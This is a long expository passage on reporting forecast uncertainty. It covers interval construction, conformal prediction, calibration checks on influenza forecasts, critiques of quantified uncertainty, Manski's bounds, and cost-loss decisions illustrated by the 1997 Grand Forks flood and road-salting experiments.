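Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, argued that climate scientists have tended to understate their findings, whereas most of the explanations above suggest that scientists overstate. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed comparisons of past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underpredicted at least some of the main effects of warming, and had overpredicted less often. They suggested that scientists may require more evidence for an alarming result than for a reassuring one, because scientists value restraint and moderation and an alarming result seems to violate both.

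Scientists can understate a danger and overstate their precision at the same time. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets, because the panel judged that the published research gave no basis for a figure. The panel disclosed this, but someone who saw only "18 to 59" would have taken the upper end to be close to the worst case. The panel's caution about including a speculative number also made the interval too narrow at the upper end, which matters most to anyone building a sea wall.

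The evidence suggests a general bias but does not establish one. Brysse and colleagues used particular examples, including the West Antarctic ice sheet and the loss of ozone over the Arctic, rather than a random sample of predictions. Errors in a set of climate projections may also share a source, such as a process that all the models omitted. A run of underpredictions would then be weaker evidence about scientists' temperament than the same number of independent errors.

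## Whether scientists can supply calibrated intervals

The argument's second premise requires scientists to supply calibrated ranges, so that those labelled 90% contain the outcome about 90% of the time. Douglas Elmendorf defended CBO's single numbers partly by saying that its models do not readily produce ranges, but a forecaster can add a rough range, such as "give or take a third", without a model that produces one. Calibration depends partly on how scientists build the range, but mostly on whether they have a record of similar forecasts to check it against.

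### Building a range

The most common method is to assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 3%, assumes that her errors follow a bell curve, and estimates their standard deviation at 1.5 percentage points. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, her 90% interval is 3 ± 1.645 × 1.5, or about 0.5% to 5.5%. This interval is too narrow if very large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, as they often are. It is also too narrow if she estimated the standard deviation from how well her model fits the data she built it on, because models usually fit the past better than they predict the future.

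A more cautious economist looks up how far her published forecasts missed. If she has made 100 forecasts, she can set aside the five worst overestimates and the five worst underestimates and use the spread of the other 90 errors. This range allows for faults in her model as well as surprises in the economy, since both contributed to the errors. She still has to assume that next year's errors will resemble the old ones.

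Simulation suits forecasts in which small errors grow. A weather service can run its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of results as a range. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) adapts image-generating AI to forecast flu. Its model treats a flu season as a picture, with weeks along one side and states along the other, and fills in the missing weeks 512 times. Leaving out the 26 highest and 26 lowest values for a given week gives roughly a 90% interval. A simulated range reflects only the differences between runs, so if every run uses the same mistaken assumption, the range can be narrow and still miss the true value.

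Researchers can ask experts for intervals when there is no model and little data. An interviewer might ask a volcanologist for a figure that the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below, then for one it has a 5% chance of exceeding, and only then for her best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. He can then ask whether she would rather bet that the outcome will fall in her range or that she will draw a white ball from a bag in which 90% of the balls are white. If she prefers the bag, she thinks her range has less than a 90% chance of containing the outcome, and she should widen it. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which the interviewer also asks each expert questions whose answers he already knows, and gives more weight to experts whose ranges were reasonably narrow and contained the right answers about as often as they should.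 This helps only to the extent that experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the real one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds ranges from past errors and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Randahl and colleagues recommend it partly because it works with any model that produces point predictions, however complicated. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a river forecaster would apply it.

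1. Take 19 past forecasts of flood crests that played no part in building the model.
2. Write down how many feet each one missed by, ignoring the direction, and sort the 19 misses from smallest to largest.
3. Find the 18th smallest, which is, say, 2.1 feet.
4. Add this to the new forecast and subtract it. A forecast of 16.9 feet becomes a 90% range of 14.8 to 19.0 feet.

If the new flood is the same sort of event as the old ones, its forecast error is equally likely to hold any place in a ranking of all 20 errors. The chance that it is among the 18 smallest is therefore 18 in 20, or 90%. This is true even if the errors don't follow a bell curve and the model is poor. A poor model's ranges will be wide because its past errors were large.

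"The same sort of event" refers to a condition called exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new cases would not change the probability of the data. A forecaster whose 19 floods all came from melting snow cannot assume exchangeability for a flood caused by the remains of a tropical storm.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all floods. Randahl and colleagues point out that standard conformal ranges often contain too few of the unusual outcomes and too many of the common ones, and that no conformal method can guarantee the right coverage for every exact set of conditions. A forecaster can sort past cases into groups, such as forecasts of small, medium and large floods, and compute a separate range for each. But a 90% range requires at least nine cases in the group, so a town with records of only four large floods cannot compute one for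 the next large flood. With exactly nine cases, the range extends as far as the largest past error in that group.

### Checking the coverage

Suppose a forecaster issues 20 intervals labelled 90%, and 14 of them contain the outcome. A calibrated forecaster would average 18. If the 20 cases are independent, the chance that exactly k of a calibrated forecaster's intervals contain the outcome is C(20, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways of choosing k cases out of 20. Adding this up for every k from 0 to 14 gives about a 1.1% chance of 14 or fewer, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation and the intervals were probably too narrow.

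Passing such a test is weak evidence of calibration. Suppose we distrust any forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the outcome 15 or fewer times out of 20. A calibrated forecaster would fail about 4% of the time, but an overprecise one, whose intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time, would still pass about 63% of the time. With 200 intervals and a pass mark of 173, the calibrated forecaster would still fail about 4% of the time, while the overprecise one would fail about 99% of the time. However, an agency that issues one forecast a year would need 200 years to collect that many intervals.

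Forecasts also share errors. A new strain of a virus can make the forecasts for all fifty states wrong in the same week, so their intervals are not fifty independent tests. The effective number of tests may be closer to the number of weeks.

Checking calibration at several probability levels can reveal errors that a single level would hide. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* compares COVID-19 forecasts for American states with later data at eleven levels, from 10% to 99%. The match was good overall, but the intervals up to 70% contained slightly too many outcomes and those from 80% upwards slightly too few. Checking only the 50% intervals would have made the forecasts seem slightly too cautious, but a hospital preparing for a bad week would have relied on the upper end of a higher-level interval, which was slightly too narrow.

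### Scoring width and misses together

A forecaster can achieve 90% coverage dishonestly by giving an absurdly wide range nine times and an absurdly narrow one the tenth. The interval score prevents this by adding a penalty for misses to the width:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the interval

α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, and each unit by which an outcome misses the interval adds 20 points to the score, where lower is better.

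| 90% interval | Score if the outcome is 50 | Score if the outcome is 63 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 20 + 20 × 3 = 80 |
| 30 to 70 | 40 | 40 |

The narrow interval wins when it contains the outcome and loses badly when it misses by three.

With a penalty of 2/α, a forecaster does best by reporting her interval honestly. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 points per unit of miss. If she raises the top of her interval by one unit, she adds one point for certain and avoids 20 points if the outcome is higher still. This improves her expected score as long as the outcome has more than a 1 in 20 chance of landing above the top. The same applies to the bottom, so she does best when she leaves 5% above and 5% below, which is exactly a 90% interval. If the penalty were only 5 points per unit, she would do best to leave 20% on each side and call a 60% interval a 90% one.

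Epidemiologists usually combine several intervals and the error of the central forecast into a weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the "de facto standard" in their field. They multiply each interval's score by α/2 before averaging, so a 90% interval (α = 0.1) is penalized by a twentieth of its width plus one point for each unit by which it misses the outcome. As a result, a forecaster with good central forecasts can score well even with intervals that are far too narrow.

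*Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, with many intervals, the weighted score approximates the continuous ranked probability score. For errors that follow a bell curve, this implies that a forecaster who gave no ranges would tie with a perfectly calibrated rival if her typical error were about 30% smaller.

In 2024–25, Lemaitre and Lessler's model came first of 36 in a national influenza forecasting contest, on both the average weighted score and the accuracy of its central forecasts. But its 90% ranges contained only 52.6% of outcomes, and its 50% ranges 14.8%. It came 11th on scores relative to a simple baseline. When the researchers later ran a version of the model on the same season using corrected hospital data, its 90% ranges contained 85% of outcomes. A test on past data can therefore look much better than the live record,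 though the researchers had also kept improving the method.

### What the influenza records show

The contest is FluSight, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since 2013. It is among the best tests of the second premise because teams must submit ranges before the outcome is known, and CDC later publishes how they did. In recent seasons, about 30 teams have forecast weekly hospital admissions, nationally and by state, for the current week and the next three. CDC combines their forecasts by taking the median at each quantile, so the upper end of the combined 95% range is the median of the teams' upper ends. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, found that this combined forecast, or ensemble, ranked among the most accurate every year.

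Its ranges were somewhat too narrow in all three seasons that Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) examined in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*.

| Season | Coverage of national 95% ranges | Coverage of state and territory 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 91.7% | 91.4% |

In 2022–23, outcomes fell outside the ranges nearly four times as often as they should have, though the figures cover only 14 weeks of a season in which flu came unusually early. The forecasts did much better in the next two seasons. In 2024–25 the national 50% ranges contained 70.2% of outcomes, so they were too cautious about ordinary weeks. The forecasts were also slightly too confident about extreme weeks that season.

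Lemaitre and Lessler report lower coverage for the same ensemble in 2024–25, when its 90% ranges contained the outcome 76% of the time. The two evaluations probably scored different weeks, places and forecast distances. Coverage can vary a lot across these even when the reported figure is "about 90%".

Many of the failures in epidemic forecasts come when the epidemic changes direction, which is when hospital managers would most like to know how many beds they might need. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the 95% ranges of nine models, including the ensemble, contained the actual figure more than 90% of the time, but coverage was lowest on 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked. The ensemble's 50% range also missed the rise in November and the decline in January. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, a review by a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found that errors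 in 2024–25 were about twice as large around the peak as before or after it. The group's models and the best models from other teams predicted the downturn far too early.

Delphi also built a model that worked like the forecaster with an almanac. It ignored the current outbreak and took its ranges from the same weeks of earlier seasons, pooled across the country. Its 90% ranges contained the actual value 90% of the time, but the group calls the model "otherwise quite inaccurate".

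Records from other countries are similar, though some ranges were too narrow and others too wide. In 26 European countries, *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) found ranges that were reliable on the whole but generally a little too narrow. In England, 90% ranges often had close to 90% coverage, according to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. The flu ranges usually contained more outcomes than they should have, but coverage dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected. New Zealand's ranges were wider than necessary. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), 95% ranges for the next 28 days contained 99.6% of the influenza data and 98.2% of the data for RSV, another respiratory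 virus.

Forecasts for a whole season are much harder to check than weekly ones. CDC published an outlook for the coming winter in August 2025, and its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the combined peak of respiratory disease fell within the expected range, although individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected. One success a year is not enough to show calibration. The previous winter's outlook was meant to offer potential scenarios, according to CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, and coverage cannot be checked for scenarios that have no probabilities attached.

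A calibrated range for next winter's flu vaccine effectiveness may also be very wide. *Mathematical AI Predicts 40% and 57% Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (2026) forecasts effectiveness in the 2026–27 season from the genetic sequences of circulating viruses. For the H3N2 strain, one of its two methods predicts 56.9%, with a 95% range of 28% to 86%, but the title gives only the two central figures. The researchers have frozen the forecast so that anyone can compare it with the results, which is good practice.

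The flu forecasts meet the second premise fairly well. Across a season, the ensemble's recent 95% ranges contained the actual outcome about 90% of the time, though less often around the peak.

### Physicists, economists and social scientists

Even careful measurement does not guarantee calibrated intervals. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants with later, better values and found that physicists had tended to understate their uncertainty. For example, the recommended value for the speed of light in 1929 was 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4, a range that just includes the modern value of about 299,792. By 1941 physicists had replaced it with 299,776, again give or take 4, which was off by about four times the stated uncertainty. Repeating a measurement reveals random error, but not an error that affects every repetition in the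 same way.

Economists have a longer record of forecasts. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, they assign probabilities to possible values of growth, inflation and unemployment. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore analysed the survey in 2024 and found that forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. The survey publishes individual answers without names, so forecasters had little to gain by showing off. Their overprecision therefore seems sincere, unlike the strategic forecasts in the Blue Chip survey, which suggests that removing the incentives to exaggerate would not be enough to produce calibrated intervals.

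In 2023 a large group of social scientists led by Igor Grossmann published the results of two forecasting tournaments. After seeing past data, teams of researchers predicted monthly figures for political polarisation, life satisfaction, prejudice and other social trends over a year. On average they did no better than simple statistical rules, such as predicting the historical mean, or than the combined guesses of members of the public. The study measured the accuracy of point forecasts, so it does not show whether the researchers' ranges would have been calibrated. But it suggests that experts' calibrated ranges would seldom be much narrower than those from a simple rule, because the experts' errors were no smaller on average.

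### AI forecasts of treatment effects

Economists and physicists have discouraging records, but language models can now give ranges too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested how well six models from OpenAI and Anthropic predicted the results of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. The models read the plans that researchers had registered before getting their results. They had no internet access, and the studies' findings came out after the models' training data ended. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, though the newest model could be fairly tested on only 862 questions from 21 papers.

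Each model gave a central forecast and an 80% range for the effect that the researchers would report. For five models, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. For the sixth and oldest, GPT-5.1, they contained 65.3%, the only coverage that differed from 80% by more than chance could easily explain. Errors also tended to be larger where the ranges were wider, so the widths partly indicated which results were hard to predict, unlike the almanac forecaster's range, which is the same every day.

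The central forecasts were also useful. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a rule that predicted the average effect found in the other papers. GPT-6 Astra did not achieve calibration by giving ranges so wide that they would almost always contain the result.

The result has limitations. Questions from the same paper are likely to share errors, so the test is closer to 36 cases than to 1,459 and could miss a modest departure from 80%. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions but could not match most of them to a usable result. She notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict. The ranges are also for the published estimate, which includes sampling error, whereas a government deciding whether to adopt a programme cares about the programme's effect in its own population.

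Even so, each of these trials was a new event with its own treatment, country and outcome, so nobody could have built up a record for any one of them. The models had records because they produced answers to many different questions in the same way. In principle, a government department could keep such a record for its own analysts.

### Recht's objection

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), responding in *Unimaginative Uncertainty* to Manski's call for officials to report uncertainty, thinks that most uncertainty cannot be quantified. Recht argues that officials want these reports to be clear and objective, so they use numbers, which in practice are nearly always error bars. The few methods for making error bars are to assume a bell curve and go two standard deviations either way, run simulations, or use past errors.

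Recht mainly objects that the probability attached to such a range depends on "an unverifiable chain of modeling decisions". When an economist gives growth a 95% chance of landing between 0% and 7%, that probability is correct only if her model is right about which variables matter, how shocks arise and how stable the economy is. She cannot add a second error bar for the chance that the model is wrong, because she would need another model to calculate it. Recht says a good engineer will just double the error bars. He also suspects forecasters of hedging, since someone who gives only probabilities "can't be wrong". He thinks only a couple of the sources of uncertainty that Manski lists can be quantified. He would rather have forecasters explain what their models leave out and how people could recover if the forecast fails.

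The flu forecasts illustrate his point about modelling decisions. Delphi's team left two abnormal pandemic seasons out of all its models. It also chose limits on past errors by hand for one model, to give ranges of "a reasonable width". Both decisions were sensible, but another team could have decided differently and published different ranges.

Forecasters who combine models must also choose how to combine their ranges. Suppose one model gives a 90% range of 10 to 20 admissions and another gives 30 to 40. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 20 to 30, a range that is unlikely under either model. Treating each model as equally likely to be right gives about 11 to 39. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* reports that the second method generally gives wider ranges, which did well in a flu season with an unusually large peak but would probably be a drawback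 in a milder one. Forecasters have to choose a method before they know which kind of season it will be.

Studies in which many analysts work on the same data support this part of the objection. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to nearly three times the odds (odds ratios of 0.89 and 2.93). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and their conclusions ranged from a large negative effect to a large positive one. The decisions the researchers recorded for each team explained very little of this variation. A confidence interval from any one team would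 have left out the uncertainty that came from choosing that team.

Yet these studies also count against Recht's broader claim, because they measured some of the uncertainty he says nobody can measure. An agency that gives its data to ten teams can see how much the answer depends on the analyst, but it cannot detect an error that all the teams share, such as a flaw in the data.

Climate modelling has the same difficulty. Several dozen groups run their own models, and Manski notes that nobody has managed to identify the best one from past climate data. A comparison usually includes whichever groups choose to take part, so its models are not a random sample of all the models that might be true. The spread between their predictions is informative, but there is no good reason to call it a 90% interval.

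Recht's objection is much weaker where forecasters make the same kind of forecast repeatedly, because they can check their ranges against what happened without verifying each modelling decision. Repeated forecasts can also show that a probabilistic forecaster was wrong, which a single forecast cannot do, as Fischhoff pointed out. Economists who were 53% confident in their forecasts, for example, were right only 23% of the time.

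Part of the objection still holds, because using a record requires assuming that the future will be enough like the past, and no record can prove that. Flu forecasters had years of experience before the 2022–23 season, but their 95% ranges that season contained only about 81% of outcomes.

### Widening ranges by the record

Recht's engineer doubles the error bars by rule of thumb, but a forecaster with a track record can calculate how much to widen them. The flu ensemble's 95% ranges in 2022–23 contained 81% of outcomes. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains 81% of outcomes extends about 1.31 standard deviations either side of the centre, and one that contains 95% extends 1.96. The ensemble's ranges should therefore have been about one and a half times as wide.

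Applying that correction the following season would have made the ranges too wide. The unadjusted ranges contained 91% to 92% of outcomes in 2023–24, and widening them by half would have raised this to about 99% under the same assumption. Because errors vary from season to season, a correction based on many seasons is more reliable than one based on a single season. In public advice, ranges that are somewhat too wide may be less harmful than ranges that are too narrow, but that depends on how people use them.

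A forecaster who has no track record cannot calibrate her intervals just by widening them. She could double her range to be safe, but she would have no grounds for calling the result a 90% interval or for assigning it any other probability.

### Bounds without probabilities

Manski drops doubtful assumptions and reports the bounds he can still support, without assigning a probability to any value inside them.

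Missing data provide the simplest case. A health agency asks a very large random sample of adults whether they have had a vaccine. Only 80% reply, and 60% of those say yes. The share of all adults who have had the vaccine is then

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × (share among those who did not reply)

The share among people who did not reply must lie between 0% and 100%, so the total lies between 48% and 68%. These bounds are 20 points apart because 20% of the sample did not reply. Asking a million more people would make a confidence interval very narrow, but it would not narrow these bounds if a fifth of them also did not reply.

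The agency can narrow the bounds by assuming more. If people who did not reply are no more likely to have had the vaccine than people who replied, the upper bound falls to 60%. If the two groups are equally likely to have had it, the range shrinks to a single figure, 60%. Many researchers routinely make this last assumption, but Manski thinks it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

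The same reasoning applies to medical treatments, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a treatment she did not receive. In an example from Manski, researchers study the patients of three clinicians separately and can say only that the probability of survival under a treatment lies between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first group, between 0.2 and 0.6 for the second, and between 0.5 and 1 for the third. If they assume that the probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect this answer. If the ranges had not overlapped, the researchers would have learned that their assumption was false.

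Bounds contain no probabilities, so Recht's complaint about invented probabilities doesn't apply to them. They are also easier to refute than intervals, because a single outcome outside the bounds shows that an assumption was wrong, while a 90% interval should miss about 10% of the time. But somebody still has to decide which assumptions are credible, and Manski admits that credibility is subjective and hard to define. Bounds on a future outcome also need some assumption about how the future will resemble the past, just as intervals do.

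Critics usually complain that bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach to missing survey data in 1954 but later played it down for that reason. Manski would answer that the evidence sometimes supports only wide bounds. Choosing between actions when only bounds are available is a separate problem.

### Grading the evidence

A forecaster can also keep the interval and add a separate rating of the evidence behind it. The interval expresses what van der Bles and colleagues call direct uncertainty, and the rating expresses what they call indirect uncertainty. Medical guideline panels often do this with GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. A panel might report that a drug prevents between 10 and 30 heart attacks per thousand patients, and that the certainty is low because the trials were poorly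 run.

A certainty grade adds information that the interval leaves out, and it discourages readers from taking "10 to 30" as the full extent of the doubt. EFSA warns that putting numbers on uncertainty can give an exaggerated impression of accuracy, which a grade is meant to reduce. But EFSA also observes that people understand verbal terms differently and that using them always involves judgement. A reader who sees "low certainty" knows to widen the range, but not whether to widen it by a tenth or ignore it altogether. Grades seem most useful as a supplement to intervals when nobody can say how large the remaining doubt is.

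### Predictions that nobody can check

The second premise holds for some kinds of prediction more than others. For weekly hospital admissions, scientists can produce ranges, compare them with outcomes within a month and correct them. They have done this publicly for years, and the results are imperfect but usable. River crests and rainfall also recur often enough, at least in ordinary conditions, for scientists to build a record.

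Calibration is harder to assess for a single event, such as the effect of a new law. But the forecaster may have predicted many other events, as Vivalt's language models had. How often the forecaster's intervals contained those outcomes is some evidence about the new case, and it is better evidence the more alike the cases are. If an analyst's 80% ranges for job-training schemes have contained the result about 80% of the time, we have some reason to trust the analyst's range for the next scheme, but less reason to trust one for a pandemic.

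For some predictions, such as CBO's estimate for the American Health Care Act, there will never be an outcome to compare with the range. CBO could still publish the quantiles that Manski asked for, but nobody could establish that they were calibrated. Giving them the same standing as a flu forecast would be a new kind of incredible certitude.

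## What an interval is worth to someone who must decide

Even a perfectly calibrated interval is of little use if it doesn't change what any reader does. The argument's third premise is that people decide better with intervals than with single numbers. Simple arithmetic shows what someone with known costs should do with and without the interval, but finding out whether people actually do it takes experiments and real cases.

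### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a town can pay C to protect itself completely against a flood, and will lose L if it stays unprotected and the flood comes. Protection costs C whatever the river does. Going without costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pL. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than pL, or when

p > C / L

The cost-loss ratio is the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. A town that can prevent a $100 million flood loss for $20 million has a ratio of 0.2, so it should protect itself whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%.

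In this invented example, forecasters expect a river to crest at 49 feet, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 feet. Two towns, Alder and Birch, each have a 51-foot levee and would lose $100 million if water came over it. Raising the levee would cost $20 million in Alder and $30 million in Birch, where the ground is softer. The top of each levee is two-thirds of a standard deviation above the forecast, so the chance of overtopping is about 25%. Alder should therefore raise its levee, because the work would cost only 20% of the potential loss, but Birch should not, because its cost would be 30%.

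A mayor who hears only "49 feet" would think either town safe by two feet and leave the levee alone. In Alder, the interval is worth $5 million on average, because without it the town accepts an expected loss of $25 million to save $20 million. In Birch, it is worth nothing, because a mayor who knew the odds would also leave the levee alone.

The right decision can change with the spread even when the forecast stays at 49 feet.

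| Standard deviation of the errors | Chance of more than 51 feet | Alder (ratio 0.2) | Birch (ratio 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 foot | 2% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 2 feet | 16% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 3 feet | 25% | Raise the levee | Do nothing |
| 6 feet | 37% | Raise the levee | Raise the levee |

This is also why calibration matters. If the true standard deviation is 3 feet but overprecise forecasters publish a range based on 2, Alder will do nothing, and the range will be no more useful to it than the single number.

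Sharpness matters too. Suppose that Alder faces a 25% chance of a flood in two springs out of five and none in the other three. A forecaster who knows only the long-run average would say 10% every year. He is calibrated, but 10% is below Alder's ratio, so the town never protects itself and loses an average of $10 million a year. With a forecaster who can tell the dangerous springs from the safe ones, the town would spend $20 million in two years out of five, an average of $8 million a year.

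Alder's mayor needs the probability of more than 51 feet, which she can work out from a 90% interval of 44 to 54 feet only if she knows the shape of the distribution. When forecasters know which threshold matters to their audience, they should probably give the chance of crossing it. An interval is more useful for an audience with many different thresholds.

The rule also depends on how much damage protection prevents and how the town feels about risk. If raising the levee would prevent only $60 million of the damage, Alder's ratio becomes 20/60, or 0.33, and the town should not raise it. A town that could never recover from a $100 million loss might reasonably act at a much lower probability, just as households insure their homes even though premiums exceed the average payout.

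### The Red River flood of 1997

In late February 1997, during a winter of record snow, the National Weather Service issued a flood outlook for the Red River of the North at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The Service predicted that the river would crest at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet if a normal amount did. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet. According to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), city officials added a three-foot margin to the higher figure and prepared for 52 feet.

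A blizzard hit the valley on 5 and 6 April. The National Weather Service's timeline of the flood shows that it kept giving a figure of 49 feet every day until 13 April, then raised it to 50 the next day. On the evening of 17 April, with the river already at 50.9 feet, it forecast a crest of 51.5 to 52. Levees failed on both banks the following day, at water levels between 51.6 and 53 feet, and the river eventually crested at 54.35 feet. Nobody in the area died, but the flood did about $3.6 billion of damage there. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's fact sheet *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022) reports damage to 83% of the homes in Grand Forks.

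The outlook was more than 5 feet too low, which was not unusual. The National Research Council puts the error in earlier floods at East Grand Forks at about 10%, or roughly 5 feet for a flood this high. The outlook's higher figure, 49 feet, was roughly a median rather than an upper limit, with about an even chance of a higher crest. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, part of its review of the disaster, found that the river had reached or passed the higher figure in 6 of the 12 outlooks issued for East Grand Forks between 1980 and 1997.

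Local decision-makers understood the 1997 flood forecast for Grand Forks in different ways. Roger Pielke's *Who decides?* (1999), quoted in the online textbook page *El Niño Policy Issues* (Oceanography in the 21st Century), drew on interviews with them that May. Some took the forecast's two figures, 47.5 and 49 feet, as the ends of a range. Others thought 49 feet was the most the river could reach, or expected exactly 49. Those who allowed for error put it at anywhere from 1 to 6 feet. On 8 April the Grand Forks Herald had reported that experts were forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest".

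The forecasters had hoped a figure above the record would alarm people, but it reassured many of them because it was only 0.2 feet above a flood the city had survived. The 1979 forecast had also been accurate to within 0.2 feet, so people had a reason to trust this one.

The past errors give a rough idea of the odds the city faced. If the average miss was 5 feet, and possible crests followed a bell curve centred on 49 feet, the chance of a crest above 52 feet was about 32%. If only one outlook in ten missed by more than 5 feet, the chance was about 16%. Even at 16%, a measure certain to prevent $3.6 billion of damage would have been worth up to about $580 million. By comparison, the Army Corps of Engineers used the February outlook to obtain $8 million for early work against the flood.

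Even with the money, the city might not have been able to build a high enough levee in time, but it had other options. The National Weather Service thinks that its series of small increases to the forecast encouraged people to add "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to protect critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods instead. Fargo, further upstream, sacrificed some streets to save other parts of the city, while Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything. If officials had known in February that 54 feet was quite possible, they would have had weeks to decide what to give up.

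We can't know whether they would have used that time well. When the reviewers asked people afterwards what forecasts they wanted, some asked for a single best estimate and some for a full set of probabilities. Others would accept a range only if it was narrow, perhaps two feet wide. The forecasting record at East Grand Forks could not have justified a range that narrow. Some said they would use only the highest value, which is reasonable for a town with a low cost-loss ratio. The top of a 90% interval usually has a 5% chance of being too low, so preparing for it makes sense if protection costs about a twentieth of the loss it prevents.

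The story also suggests that people can make good decisions without a range. At a press conference in March, the head of the National Weather Service predicted record floods, promising "more water than you've ever seen before", according to the National Research Council. Sales of flood insurance then rose dramatically. That warning was enough for a household deciding whether to buy a fairly cheap policy, but the engineers building the levees needed to know how much more water to expect.

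Grand Forks is also famous because the forecast failed there. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* reports that crests at all the other forecast points on the river came within one or two feet of the outlook. A town that prepared for five extra feet every spring would waste a great deal of money, so it needs to know how likely that much extra water is, not only that forecasts can be wrong.

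### Experiments with road salt

In *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) tested whether people act on probabilities when they have them. Each player in the study's game runs a road maintenance company and decides every night whether to salt the roads. Players decided better when the temperature forecast came with the chance of freezing. They also decided better when the forecast came with a range of one standard error either side of it and the chance that the temperature would fall inside that range. This second format is close to the intervals in the third premise.

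Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, used a version of the game to test what happens when forecasts become less accurate. They reported this work in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), and LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes three experiments in detail.

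In the main experiment, 304 people recruited from introductory psychology courses played for 120 virtual nights. Salting cost $1,000. A player who did not salt paid a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to 32°F or below. The cost-loss ratio was therefore one-sixth, and the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. At the end, players received one real dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000.

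Every player saw a forecast such as "The expected nighttime low temperature is 35°F". One group saw nothing else. Another also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group was not told the probability but received advice from a computer that applied the 17% rule correctly. The nights fell into two halves with the same predicted temperatures, but the average forecast error was 3.3°F in one half and 6.5°F in the other.

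LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so players got no credit for luck. The table shows the average nightly cost above that of perfect play for players who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

| What players saw | Smaller forecast errors | Larger forecast errors |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 |
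| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 |

Both ways of giving the probability led to significantly better decisions than the temperature alone, and the gap was widest when the forecasts were poor. With the larger errors, every night had at least a 26% chance of freezing, so players should always have salted. LeClerc found that on nights when salting was right under both levels of error, players with probabilities salted more often as errors grew (72% of the time instead of 64%), while players without them salted less often (58% instead of 63%). The players without probabilities seem to have reacted to bad forecasts by ignoring the danger, even though larger errors meant a higher chance of freezing.

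The benefit was not universal. Among the 134 players who saw the less accurate forecasts first, those given probabilities did not do significantly better than the others, even after the forecasts improved. LeClerc suggests that the early errors did lasting damage.

Players with probabilities also did badly when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting. They salted less often on those nights than players without probabilities did. Only 2 of the 155 players with probabilities described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Among those who said they had used a cut-off, the average was about 27 days in 100 in one group and 31% in the other. The correct cut-off was 17%, so many players used the probability but acted as though salt cost nearly twice as much as it did.

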